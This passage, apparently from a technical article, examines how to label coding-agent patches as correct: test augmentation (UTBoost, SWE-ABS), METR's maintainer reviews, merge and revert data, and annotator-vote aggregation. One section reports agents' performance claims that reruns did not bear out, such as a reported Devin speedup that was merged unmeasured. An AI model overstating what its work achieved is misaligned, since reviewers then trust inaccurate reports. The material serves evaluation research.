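If 200 random tests find no difference between the patch and the reference fix, the share of inputs that expose one is probably below about 1.5%, because with a larger share, all 200 tests would miss the difference less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the patch has a 98.5% chance of being correct. A patch that fails on one input in a thousand is still wrong, and users may run into that input every day.

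The agent's faulty patch to `split_bill` is easy to catch this way. With three people, it loses a cent whenever the total leaves a remainder of two, which is true of a third of all totals, so ten random totals would miss the fault less than 2% of the time. The value of *p* depends on the generator as well as on the fault. A generator that produces only ordinary numbers as coordinates will never create an imaginary one, so *p* is zero for the SymPy fault and no number of its tests will expose it.

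The failure rate also varies from one wrong patch to another, and the average doesn't show this variation. Suppose half of the wrong patches fail on 1% of the inputs that the generator can produce, and the other half fail on none of them. The average is still 0.5%, but 200 tests miss 13% of the first half and all of the second, or about 57% of the wrong patches overall. They would miss 37% if every wrong patch failed on 0.5% of the inputs.

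PatchDiff increases *p* by having a model read both patches and choose an input likely to make them behave differently. But its tests aren't independent, because the same model writes them all from similar prompts. If the first ten files don't test imaginary coordinates, the next 90 may not either. Applying the formula to 100 such files would overstate how thorough the search was.

### Adding the new tests to the benchmark

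A test that exposes one wrong patch can also catch others, so researchers have added generated tests to benchmarks. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran them on the reference fixes and on patches that had already passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the case and agreed on whether the original tests had been inadequate.

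One of their cases comes from seaborn, a library for statistical charts. The issue was that a curve-fitting function could not handle missing data in its two inputs, *x* and *y*. The original test removed values from both. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the inputs then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when a new test removed a value from *x* alone.

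UTBoost found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had written 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and the new tests rejected 92 of them (15.7%).

SWE-ABS, the later system whose tests rejected a fifth of the leading agents' passing patches, goes further by creating wrong patches of its own. Yu and colleagues first had GPT-5 write tests for the code that each reference fix affects, and loosen tests that depended on details of that fix. The model then wrote up to two altered versions of each fix that still passed the original tests. In one astropy task, the reference fix accepts the word "NO" in a data file in any capitalisation, but an altered version accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". The majority of three model judgments determined whether each altered version was equivalent to the reference fix. GPT-5 added a test if a non-equivalent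 version passed the new tests, and loosened the test responsible if an equivalent version failed.

The resulting tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, while UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches. Part of the gap probably comes from a stronger model and a more thorough search. But some of the extra rejections may be unfair, since a test written with access to the reference fix can require a detail that the issue doesn't specify.

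SWE-ABS repaired such tests in 53 tasks before computing the results. In one of these, pytest crashed when it displayed certain binary values. The developers' fix converts them to text safely and happens to limit the text to 42 characters. A generated test required the 42-character limit, although the issue didn't mention it and the conversion function's default limit is 240.

In the published counts, leaving out the 53 tasks whose generated tests had to be repaired lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so about a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections. Even after the repairs, the new tests reject at least one passing patch in 45 of the 53 tasks (85%), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). The original tests for those 53 tasks may have been unusually weak, or the repairs may have left some of the new tests too strict.

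SWE-ABS reports a "false-negative rate" of 10.6%, which is those 53 tasks as a share of all 500. This doesn't settle the question because it doesn't measure what share of correct patches the final tests reject. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error, such as faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35), but they had no category for patches that should have passed.

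Some of these verdicts are hard to reach, as a Django task shows. The issue asked the developers to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value has to be text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches leave out the conversion and fail a new test because they crash when the password isn't text, such as an integer. They are wrong only if Django is supposed to accept such passwords.

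### When the evaluation misreads the test results

Some labels are wrong even though the existing tests were good enough to catch the fault. Instead of receiving test results directly, SWE-bench's evaluation program reads test names and results from a text log, using a short set of hand-written patterns for each project.

UTBoost reports that these patterns often failed when a test's log entry took up more than one line. In a Django task, the log printed a test's name on one line and its description, "Regression for #9362", on the next, followed by "ok". The evaluation program mistook the description for the name and added it to the list of tests that a patch must pass. If a real test is missing from that list, a patch can break it and still count as a success.

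Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that handles such entries and used it to rebuild the lists. The rebuilt lists differed for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 79 patches recorded as passes turned out to be failures. In SWE-bench Lite, which shares some tasks with Verified, the lists changed for 164 of 300 tasks, and 64 recorded passes turned out to be wrong. The corrected parser and the new tests together overturned 169 passes in Verified. Before the corrections, Amazon's agent led the leaderboard with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%, but afterwards they tied at 53.6%.

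## Developer acceptance as a label

Tests and comparisons with the reference fix don't show whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch. To find out, researchers can ask maintainers to review patches for a study, or look up what maintainers did with patches submitted to a live project. Either way, the maintainers' decision depends on more than whether the patch is correct.

### Hypothetical and actual merge decisions

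A maintainer who reviews a patch for a study makes a hypothetical decision, because nobody merges the patch afterwards. The researchers choose the patches, can conceal who wrote them, and get an answer for every one. In a live project, maintainers decide whether to accept code they will have to look after. They can also ignore a patch, ask for changes or edit it themselves.

| What the decision reflects | Hypothetical decision | Actual decision |
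|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faults the reviewer notices | Faults that reviewers or the project's automatic checks catch |
| Style and scope | Count against the patch as submitted | Somebody can correct them before merging |
| Tests | Depends on the study's instructions | The project may demand new tests |
| Trust in the author | Little, if the researchers conceal the author | Possibly a lot |
| Reviewer's time | The study pays for it | Scarce, so a patch can fail because nobody looks at it |

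Suppose an agent's repair of `split_bill` distributes every leftover cent but also reformats the whole file. A maintainer may well reject this correct patch because they would have to search 300 changed lines for the three that matter. The agent's patch that loses a cent on a bill of 101 is short and tidy, and a maintainer who tests only the bill from the issue would probably merge it.

Maintainers can also write down in advance what they would accept. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades a patch with hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. A single verdict on whether a patch is mergeable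 mixes these criteria, so correctness labels require the separate scores. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, so it has an interest in the results of such benchmarks.

### METR's study of 296 agent patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study comparing hypothetical merge decisions with the test results of SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

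The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 appear to have passed the tests and 31 to have failed. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR removed stray debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers then reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally work.

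METR told the reviewers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. It divided the work into waves so that no reviewer saw the same issue twice within a wave. Reviewers were neither harsher nor more lenient in later waves, so seeing an issue more than once probably didn't affect their decisions much.

The reviews differed from normal ones in two ways. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the system that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each proposed change. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had instructed the agents to write any. Ignoring missing tests favours the agents. Telling maintainers that the patches had passed the grader may also favour the agents, because reviewers who believe the tests passed have less reason to search for faults.

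For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason. The maintainer also estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

The models scored an average of 34.9 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests. The gap fell to 24.2 points after METR adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting some human patches. These gaps imply that an average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, while the maintainers accepted its patches on about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

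The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study can't separate the project's strictness from the reviewer's. The two scikit-learn maintainers split the patches, so the study also doesn't show how often two maintainers of one project would agree.

METR also found that the adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This result is weak because its standard error is 5.5 points, and counting only the leading model at each date shrinks the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

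### Why the maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers could give one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Only the first two make a patch incorrect. A patch rejected for verbose code or for breaking the project's conventions may still work correctly.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed and still didn't work. The share of patches they accepted hardly rose with Claude 4 Opus, though poor quality was the only objection to more of the patches. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, quality improved as well. GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those of the Anthropic models. An evaluator who labelled every rejected patch "wrong" would therefore count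 many disagreements about style as false passes by the tests, and the number would depend on which model wrote the patches.

The study's main result is that maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This doesn't mean that half of them are wrong, because some were rejected for quality. Relabelling all the quality rejections "correct" would also be a mistake, since a maintainer who has already decided to send a patch back for its style has little reason to keep looking for bugs.

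METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Some of the gap therefore comes from what METR calls the last mile of acceptance, but most of it remains when maintainers can forgive minor faults.

### The patches that had failed the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. If some correct patches fail the tests, this assumption makes the maintainers look stricter than they are.

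To check whether the tests rejected valid patches, METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. Only one issue (3.7%) had a failed patch that the maintainers considered valid. Correcting for this rate barely changed the results.

METR's check is small, and its patches came from a pilot and a later spot check, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one issue in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Aggarwal and Hu judged the tests too strict in 23% of the benchmark's tasks. Both results can be right, since an overly strict test doesn't reject every correct patch, but METR's check isn't strong evidence that the tests are fair.

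### Maintainers rejected a third of the patches already merged

METR mixed in 47 human-written reference fixes that the projects had already merged. The most important result for anyone using such decisions as labels is that the maintainers accepted only 32 of these fixes (68%).

METR attributes this mainly to differences in judgment. The maintainers rated the average reference fix as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and rated about 85% of the fixes at 80% or higher. They usually asked for small changes, and two maintainers can easily disagree about whether one is worth requesting.

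Other causes probably contributed. The issues are old, and a project's standards can change. METR's reviewers lacked the test results and discussion that the original reviewers had. Some reference fixes are also defective, so a few of the rejections may have been right.

One maintainer's rejection of a patch is fairly weak evidence that the project wouldn't merge it, and weaker evidence that the patch is wrong.

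### Dividing by 68%

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, on the grounds that maintainers accept only 68% of the patches that deserve acceptance. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, METR reports 50%.

The calculation assumes that maintainers never accept an unmergeable patch. To see what happens without that assumption, write *t* for the share of patches that are really mergeable and *f* for the share of unmergeable patches that maintainers accept anyway. The observed acceptance rate is then

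observed = 0.68*t* + *f*(1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed − *f*) / (0.68 − *f*).

For an observed rate of 34%, the results are:

| Unmergeable patches accepted (*f*) | Patches really mergeable (*t*) | Accepted patches that are unmergeable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 46% | 8% |
| 10% | 41% | 17% |
| 20% | 29% | 42% |

If maintainers accept one in ten unmergeable patches, the model's adjusted score should be about 41% instead of 50%. So if the 68% is right, METR's adjusted scores are upper bounds, and the real gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is at least as large as reported.

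In METR's data, patches that failed the tests counted as rejected without a maintainer's decision, which limits *f*. If half of the unmergeable patches fail the tests and maintainers accept 10% of the rest, *f* is only 5%. But nobody has measured *f*. Doing so would require giving maintainers patches already known to be unmergeable, and the closest the study has to these are the 31 failed patches. METR treats the one exception among the 27 issues as a mistake by the tests, but the maintainer may have been wrong instead, and there is no way to tell from the study.

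The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, an observed 34% would adjust to between 43% and 63%, even if *f* is zero.

The rate at which maintainers accepted the reference fixes may also be too high for agents' patches. Those fixes are in the code maintainers work on every day, so they may have recognised some of them and accepted them more readily. If maintainers would accept only 60% of equally mergeable patches from agents, the adjusted score would be 57%.

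The division corrects the overall rate but not individual labels. If *f* is zero and half of the patches are mergeable, maintainers reject 32% of that half, which is 16% of all patches. They reject 66% of patches overall, so about a quarter of the rejected patches are mergeable, and the calculation can't identify which ones. A grader that correctly passed one of them would be scored as wrong.

### How far the METR results apply today

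METR notes that it studied one benchmark, with one way of running the agents and without the projects' usual checks. The agents also had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after getting comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems.

The study's five models are old by now, having come out between mid-2024 and September 2025. When the study appeared, The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* noted that it didn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The 24 points apply to the five models tested and shouldn't be subtracted from a current model's score. The 68% depends less on the models because it concerns human patches and human reviewers.

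### What happens to agents' pull requests in live projects

To study developers' actual decisions, most researchers use *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Many studies use only the 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code opened these between December 2024 and July 2025, so they too come from older agents.

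Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, report that projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests from coding agents, closed 21.6% without merging and had left 6.9% open. Merge rates for individual agents ranged from 82.6% for Codex to 43.0% for Copilot. They also vary by type of change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports merge rates of 84% for documentation and 64% for fixes, which are closest to the patches discussed here.

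Such rates depend heavily on which pull requests a researcher keeps. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, and only from projects with certain licences. Copilot's rate rose to 68.0% and Codex's fell to 77.9%. This selection alone cut Codex's lead over Copilot from 40 points to 10.

The people who merge a patch may also have left no record of reviewing it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of the 33,596 pull requests. Agents alone reviewed another 7,625. A person took part in reviewing the remaining 5,350, or 16%, though maintainers can also read a patch without leaving a record.

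The person who merges an agent's patch is often the one who requested it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the GitHub account of whoever started the agent. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 77.51% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the account that submitted them, compared with 57.63% of human ones. In these cases, the merge is evidence that a developer was satisfied with the agent's work, but not that an independent reviewer agreed.

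The meaning of a merge can also change within one organisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose developers increasingly used AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, so someone collecting merged patches as correct examples couldn't have told from it that human review had become less common.

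### Why merged does not mean correct

Changes meant to speed up a program are a good test of merge decisions because their descriptions often make claims that others can measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 such changes by agents. In one, Devin reported that it had cut the running time of a function in the scheduling application Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, and another approved the change. They merged it 1.1 hours after it arrived, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

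Qi, Li and colleagues reran 30 merged changes that were meant to speed up programs. Eighteen achieved the claimed speedup, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant speedup or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Such differences can be harmless, but a change meant only to speed up a program shouldn't normally cause any. The sample included only changes that edited a test, so the proportions may not hold for merged changes in general.

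The project's history did predict whether a patch was merged. As an agent built up a record of accepted work in a project, its acceptance rate rose from between 31% and 37% to 70%. Acceptance also rose with the project's earlier merge rate on other agent pull requests, from 33% to 84%. The researchers found no such difference for tests or measurements. Maintainers may have been judging the agent as much as the patch. It's also possible that some projects are easier for agents to work on, which would have made both past and present patches better there.

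The merged version of a patch may differ from the one the agent first submitted. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in early 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of pull requests that the same developers had written without the agent. Of the merged agent pull requests, 45.1% were revised first, and bug fixes were the most common kind of revision (47.7%). A label taken from the merge applies to the final version. Attaching it to the agent's original patch could mark that patch as correct even though a reviewer had caught bugs in it.

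### Later fixes and reverts

If a merged patch is wrong, someone may later fix or revert it, and researchers have used these fixes and reverts to look for bad merges.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched for pull requests that repaired an earlier one within 30 days. A later fix that touched the same file counted as a candidate, and 22.9% of merged agent pull requests had one. Two changes to one file can be unrelated, so annotators and a language model checked whether each candidate directly fixed something the earlier change had introduced. Only 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had a fix that passed this check. A person reviewed a sample of the candidates the model had accepted and agreed with it on 90% of them.

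In the period with data for both agents and people, the verified rates were 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat their rates as minimums because the method misses slower repairs, repairs in other files and repairs made as part of larger changes. It also misses faults that nobody noticed within the month.

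A revert undoes an earlier change, which sounds like clearer evidence. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted reverts over 90 days and found a rate of 11.5% for human pull requests. His rates for the three agents with the most data rank them quite differently from the follow-up fixes:

| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
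| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |

Codex looks worst by one measure and best by the other. The studies drew on different projects, but the definition of a revert probably explains part of the conflict. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and counted later commits to that file whose messages resembled those of reverts. Such a commit may have undone somebody else's change, so a patch to a frequently changed file is more likely to be counted as reverted.

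Even a confirmed revert doesn't prove a patch wrong. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because developers also undo changes when they redesign or reorganise code. A follow-up fix that someone has read and confirmed is better evidence of a fault. The lack of such a fix is only weak evidence that the patch is correct, because a wrong patch can sit in a project for years until somebody enters an input that triggers the fault.

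### Why closed does not mean wrong

Maintainers close patches for many reasons. In Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, two annotators independently examined each of 353 agent pull requests that projects had closed without merging:

| Reason for closing | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's change visibly failed, for example in tests or according to a reviewer | 126 | 35.7% |
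| Workflow, such as duplicates, inactivity or a newer version | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of about 0.90. The share of visible failures was 47.8% for Codex but 24.2% for Devin, so treating every closed patch as wrong would also distort a comparison between agents.

Watanabe and colleagues found even fewer rejections that clearly concerned faulty code. Of 92 rejected pull requests, 64.1% had no explanation. In 12.0%, the project had chosen another solution, and in 5.4% the developer had opened the pull request only to trigger automatic checks. One pull request was rejected for introducing bugs or breaking existing behaviour. These categories are less certain than those of Peralta and colleagues because the two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.49. The share of unexplained cases is larger than in Peralta and colleagues' study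 partly because that study excluded pull requests without human comments.

Maintainers also reject working code because they want a different design. When Nachuma and Zibran read 30 unmerged pull requests, they attributed 10 to disagreements about design, 7 to incomplete solutions and 2 to incorrect code or failed automatic checks.

Some rejected patches work as claimed. Qi, Li and colleagues were able to rerun 23 rejected performance changes and found that the claimed improvement held in six. The higher success rate among merged changes, 18 of 30, is not good evidence that maintainers judge patches well, because the rejected changes all came with a reported measurement and the merged ones all included a test edit. The researchers also checked the rejected changes only in a small pilot, with three runs each, mostly on test workloads that an agent had built.

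A patch closed without a stated reason is best treated as unlabelled. Peralta and colleagues recommend analysing such patches separately or leaving them out. Patches closed for workflow reasons need the same caution. A duplicate, for example, may be correct or broken, and the maintainer who closed it may never have checked.

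## Combining disagreeing judgments into one label

An evaluator usually needs one label per patch to calculate a grader's error rates. When annotators disagree about a patch, someone has to choose a rule for combining their judgments into one label. The choice of rule affects which patches are mislabeled.

| Rule | What happens to a split vote | Label error it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The patch leaves the set | Few errors of either kind, but the hard patches disappear |
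| Majority | The larger side wins | Wrong patches look correct if most annotators overlook the fault |
| Most severe rating | One rejection is enough | Correct patches look wrong |
| Discussion to consensus | The annotators talk until they agree | Depends on who is most persuasive |
| Senior adjudicator | One person decides | That person's own mistakes |
| "Uncertain" class | The patch stays in the set without a verdict | Neither, but the grader's error rates become ranges |

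For example, three annotators might judge each patch independently, each accepting 25% of the wrong patches and rejecting 5% of the correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong patches labelled correct | Correct patches labelled wrong | Patches discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15.6% | 0.7% | None |
| Most severe rating | 1.6% | 14.3% | None |
| Unanimity | 1.6% | 0.01% | 56% of the wrong, 14% of the correct |

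Taking the most severe rating, as OpenAI did to screen tasks for SWE-bench Verified, misses few faults but mislabels many correct patches. If 100 of 1,000 patches are wrong, it labels about 98 of them "wrong", along with about 128 correct ones. A grader that rightly passes those 128 would appear to have a very high false-pass rate.

The effects of discussion and adjudication are harder to calculate. Discussion is good at correcting oversights, because an annotator who never tried a bill of 101 cents will usually concede when a colleague shows them the output. But people also give way to confident or senior colleagues. The team can measure the original disagreement only if it keeps the first votes. An adjudicator makes the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. An adjudicator who doesn't care which type of exception a function raises will label every patch disputed on that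 point "correct".

### Unanimous patches are easier

Keeping only patches that all annotators agree on gives cleaner labels, but it changes what the evaluator measures. Suppose half of the wrong patches have an obvious fault, which each annotator catches 95% of the time, and half have a subtle one, which each catches 60% of the time. Five independent annotators will all reject 77% of the obvious cases (0.95⁵) but only 8% of the subtle ones (0.6⁵), so 91% of the wrong patches they all reject have an obvious fault.

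Suppose obvious and subtle faults are equally common, and a grader passes 2% of the patches with obvious faults and 40% of those with subtle ones. Its true false-pass rate is 21%, but the rate measured on unanimously rejected patches is only 5.5%. Majority labels give about 17%, which is still too low but much closer.

The US Food and Drug Administration warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that leaving out difficult cases makes a medical test look better than it will be in use. Medical statisticians call this spectrum bias.

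The effect of discarding disputed patches depends on whether the patches that are hard for annotators are also hard for the grader. In the study by Le and colleagues, keeping only the 118 patches with unanimous labels would have removed 10 of the 27 that DiffTGen had shown to behave differently from the reference fix. But DiffTGen's detection rate was about 18% on both the unanimous and the majority labels. A test generator can miss a fault that is obvious to a reader, so removing the patches that people find hard didn't raise its detection rate. A language-model reviewer also reads the code, so its score would probably rise more.

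### What five votes are worth

The case for majority voting is that independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each of five annotators is right with probability 0.85, the probability that at least three are right is

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 0.973.

The majority is therefore wrong on fewer than 3% of patches, compared with 15% for a single annotator.

Now suppose all five are wrong on the same 10% of patches, perhaps because none of them thinks to try an unusual input. To keep the same individual accuracy of 85%, each must be right on 94.4% of the rest. The majority is then right on 99.8% of the rest, or 90% of all patches.

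| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 97% | 90% |
| Two annotators agree | 75% | 91% |
| All five agree | 44% | 78% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.02% | 13% |

The annotators with the blind spot agree with one another more often, but their majority labels are worse. Requiring unanimity doesn't help, because they all agree on every patch in the blind spot.

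Hiring more annotators of the same kind doesn't fix a blind spot they all share. If nine annotators erred independently, their majority vote would be right 99.4% of the time, but with the blind spot its accuracy can't rise above 90%. Having someone look for faults in a different way would probably help more, for example by running the patch on unusual inputs while the others read the code.

### Weighting annotators by their estimated error rates

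Majority voting gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. If the true labels were known, an organiser could measure each annotator's accuracy and weight the votes accordingly, but then nobody would need the votes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate both the error rates and the true answers from the votes alone. They were trying to combine patient histories taken by different doctors. For patches, the method works like this:

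1. Give each patch a provisional label, such as the majority verdict.
2. Treat those labels as true. Estimate the share of patches that are wrong, and for each annotator, how often they reject wrong patches and how often they reject correct ones.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each patch is wrong, given its votes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting a patch that is 70% likely to be wrong as 0.7 of a wrong patch. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

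In an invented example, Ada, Ben and Cleo judge 500 patches, half of them wrong. Ada rejects 90% of wrong patches and 10% of correct ones. Ben and Cleo each reject 60% of wrong patches and 20% of correct ones. Their mistakes are independent, and the vote counts exactly match those expected from these rates. The method's only input is the first two columns of the table.

| Who rejects the patch | Patches | Really wrong | Majority label | Final estimate that it is wrong |
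|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 82 | 81 | Wrong | 99% |
| Ada and one other | 116 | 108 | Wrong | 93% |
| Ada alone | 52 | 36 | Correct | 69% |
| Ben and Cleo | 18 | 9 | Wrong | 50% |
| Ben alone or Cleo alone | 84 | 12 | Correct | 14% |
| Nobody | 148 | 4 | Correct | 3% |

By majority vote, 216 patches are wrong and 284 correct. Ada rejected 198 of those 216 and 52 of those 284. Ben and Cleo each accepted 58 of the 216 and 242 of the 284. For a patch that only Ada rejected, step 3 multiplies the share of wrong patches by the probability of each vote, and then does the same for correct patches:

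- If the patch is wrong: 216/500 × 198/216 × 58/216 × 58/216 = 0.0286
- If it is correct: 284/500 × 52/284 × 242/284 × 242/284 = 0.0755

The probability that the majority label is wrong is 0.0286 / (0.0286 + 0.0755), or 27%. The next two rounds of Dawid and Skene's procedure, which they call "slow but sure", raise this to 35% and 39%. It eventually settles at 69%, overturning the majority label.

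The majority labels are right for 86% of the patches, while the final estimates are right for about 90%, the same as following Ada alone. The final estimates also show that the 18 patches only Ben and Cleo rejected are a toss-up, which a majority vote doesn't show.

Estimating the two error rates separately also makes it possible to weight an annotator's acceptances and rejections differently, as *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) explains. An annotator who rejects nearly everything may have low accuracy, but their acceptance is still strong evidence that a patch is correct if they accept correct patches much more often than wrong ones. If they reject 90% of both, their judgments have no influence on the result.

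### When the model trusts the wrong people

The method assumes that, among patches with the same true status, one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If that is false, its labels can be less accurate than those from a method that ignores most of the votes.

Suppose Ben and Cleo judge patches only by their resemblance to the reference fix, so they always vote alike and always form the majority. Each is still right 70% of the time, and Ada is right 90% of the time. Step 2 therefore estimates Ben and Cleo's accuracy at 100% and Ada's at only 66%. Step 3 then assigns their labels with complete certainty, so nothing changes in later rounds. The final labels are right for 70% of the patches, although Ada's alone would have been right for 90%.

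The votes may not show whether the annotators' mistakes were independent. With three annotators and two possible verdicts, the method estimates seven quantities (the share of wrong patches and two error rates per annotator). The frequencies of the eight possible vote combinations provide only seven independent numbers, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the mistakes were independent. The FDA cautions that different models of this kind can fit the same data equally well but give very different error rates, and recommends reporting results for several models. The method also needs most annotators to be better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter note that it can't separate true labels from false ones if too many annotators are usually wrong.

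In their own application, they collected far more judgments than a patch study usually does. They recruited people online to decide which dictionary sense of a word each sentence used, and gathered up to 25 judgments for each use of 45 English words. For 42 of the words, the model gave 80% of its labels a probability above 99%. They left out differences in difficulty between sentences to keep the model simple, and acknowledge that including them would have made the estimates of annotators' accuracy less certain.

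The 35 developers in the Java study each judged 27 patches, only about five of which were correct by majority vote. That is too few to estimate reliably how often one developer rejects correct patches, so it would be safer to use the method to find labels worth rechecking than to set the labels.

### Rechecking only the labels that the grader disputes

Medical researchers use the terms "discrepant analysis" and "discrepant resolution" for rechecking only disputed results. This makes the grader look more accurate than it is, even if every recheck gives the right answer.

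Take the earlier grader, which passes 20 of 100 wrong patches and 810 of 900 correct ones. Suppose the annotators made 38 mistakes:

| True status and original label | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, labelled wrong | 8 | 72 |
| Wrong, labelled correct | 12 | 8 |
| Correct, labelled wrong | 16 | 2 |
| Correct, labelled correct | 794 | 88 |

With the original labels, the grader passes 24 of the 98 patches labelled wrong, so its false-pass rate appears to be 24%. An expert then rechecks the 120 disputed patches without making any mistakes. Sixteen labels change from wrong to correct and eight from correct to wrong. With the corrected labels, the grader passes 8 of the 90 patches labelled wrong, or 9%.

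The true rate is 20%. The recheck corrected 24 of the 38 label errors but made the estimate much less accurate, because it didn't correct the labels of the 12 wrong patches that both the annotators and the grader had accepted, which make up most of the grader's false passes.

The FDA gives a similar example with 220 patients. A new test agreed with an older one on 211 of them, or 95.9%. After a reliable third test settled the nine disagreements, agreement appeared to rise to 99.5%, and the new test seemed to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition. It had actually detected 44 of 51, because both tests had missed six people, whom nobody retested, and wrongly flagged one healthy person. The agency adds that even settling disagreements by tossing a coin would make the agreement look better.

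The same thing can happen with patches. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus found ten wrong labels among the patches their tests flagged. Correcting only those labels would lower the tests' apparent false-alarm rate from 6.2% (16 of 257) to 2.4% (6 of 247). The corrections are useful, but some of the 241 patches that the tests didn't flag may be mislabeled too.

Medical studies still differ on whether to revise results after investigating only the discrepant ones. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results "improved" to 95.3% after an investigation of 62 discrepant results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* also retested only discordant specimens but didn't change any results, because the retests couldn't establish which result was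 correct.

The safest remedy is to recheck every label, as Shen and colleagues did with their 90 Django patches. If that takes too much work, an evaluator can recheck all the disputed labels and a random share of the others, then scale up the number of errors found in that share. In the example, the grader and the labels agree that 806 patches are correct. Rechecking a random quarter of these would find about three of the 12 hidden false passes, and multiplying by four would give the right total. But a count of three is compatible with anything from 4 to just over 30 hidden errors, so the random share has to be large when such errors are rare.

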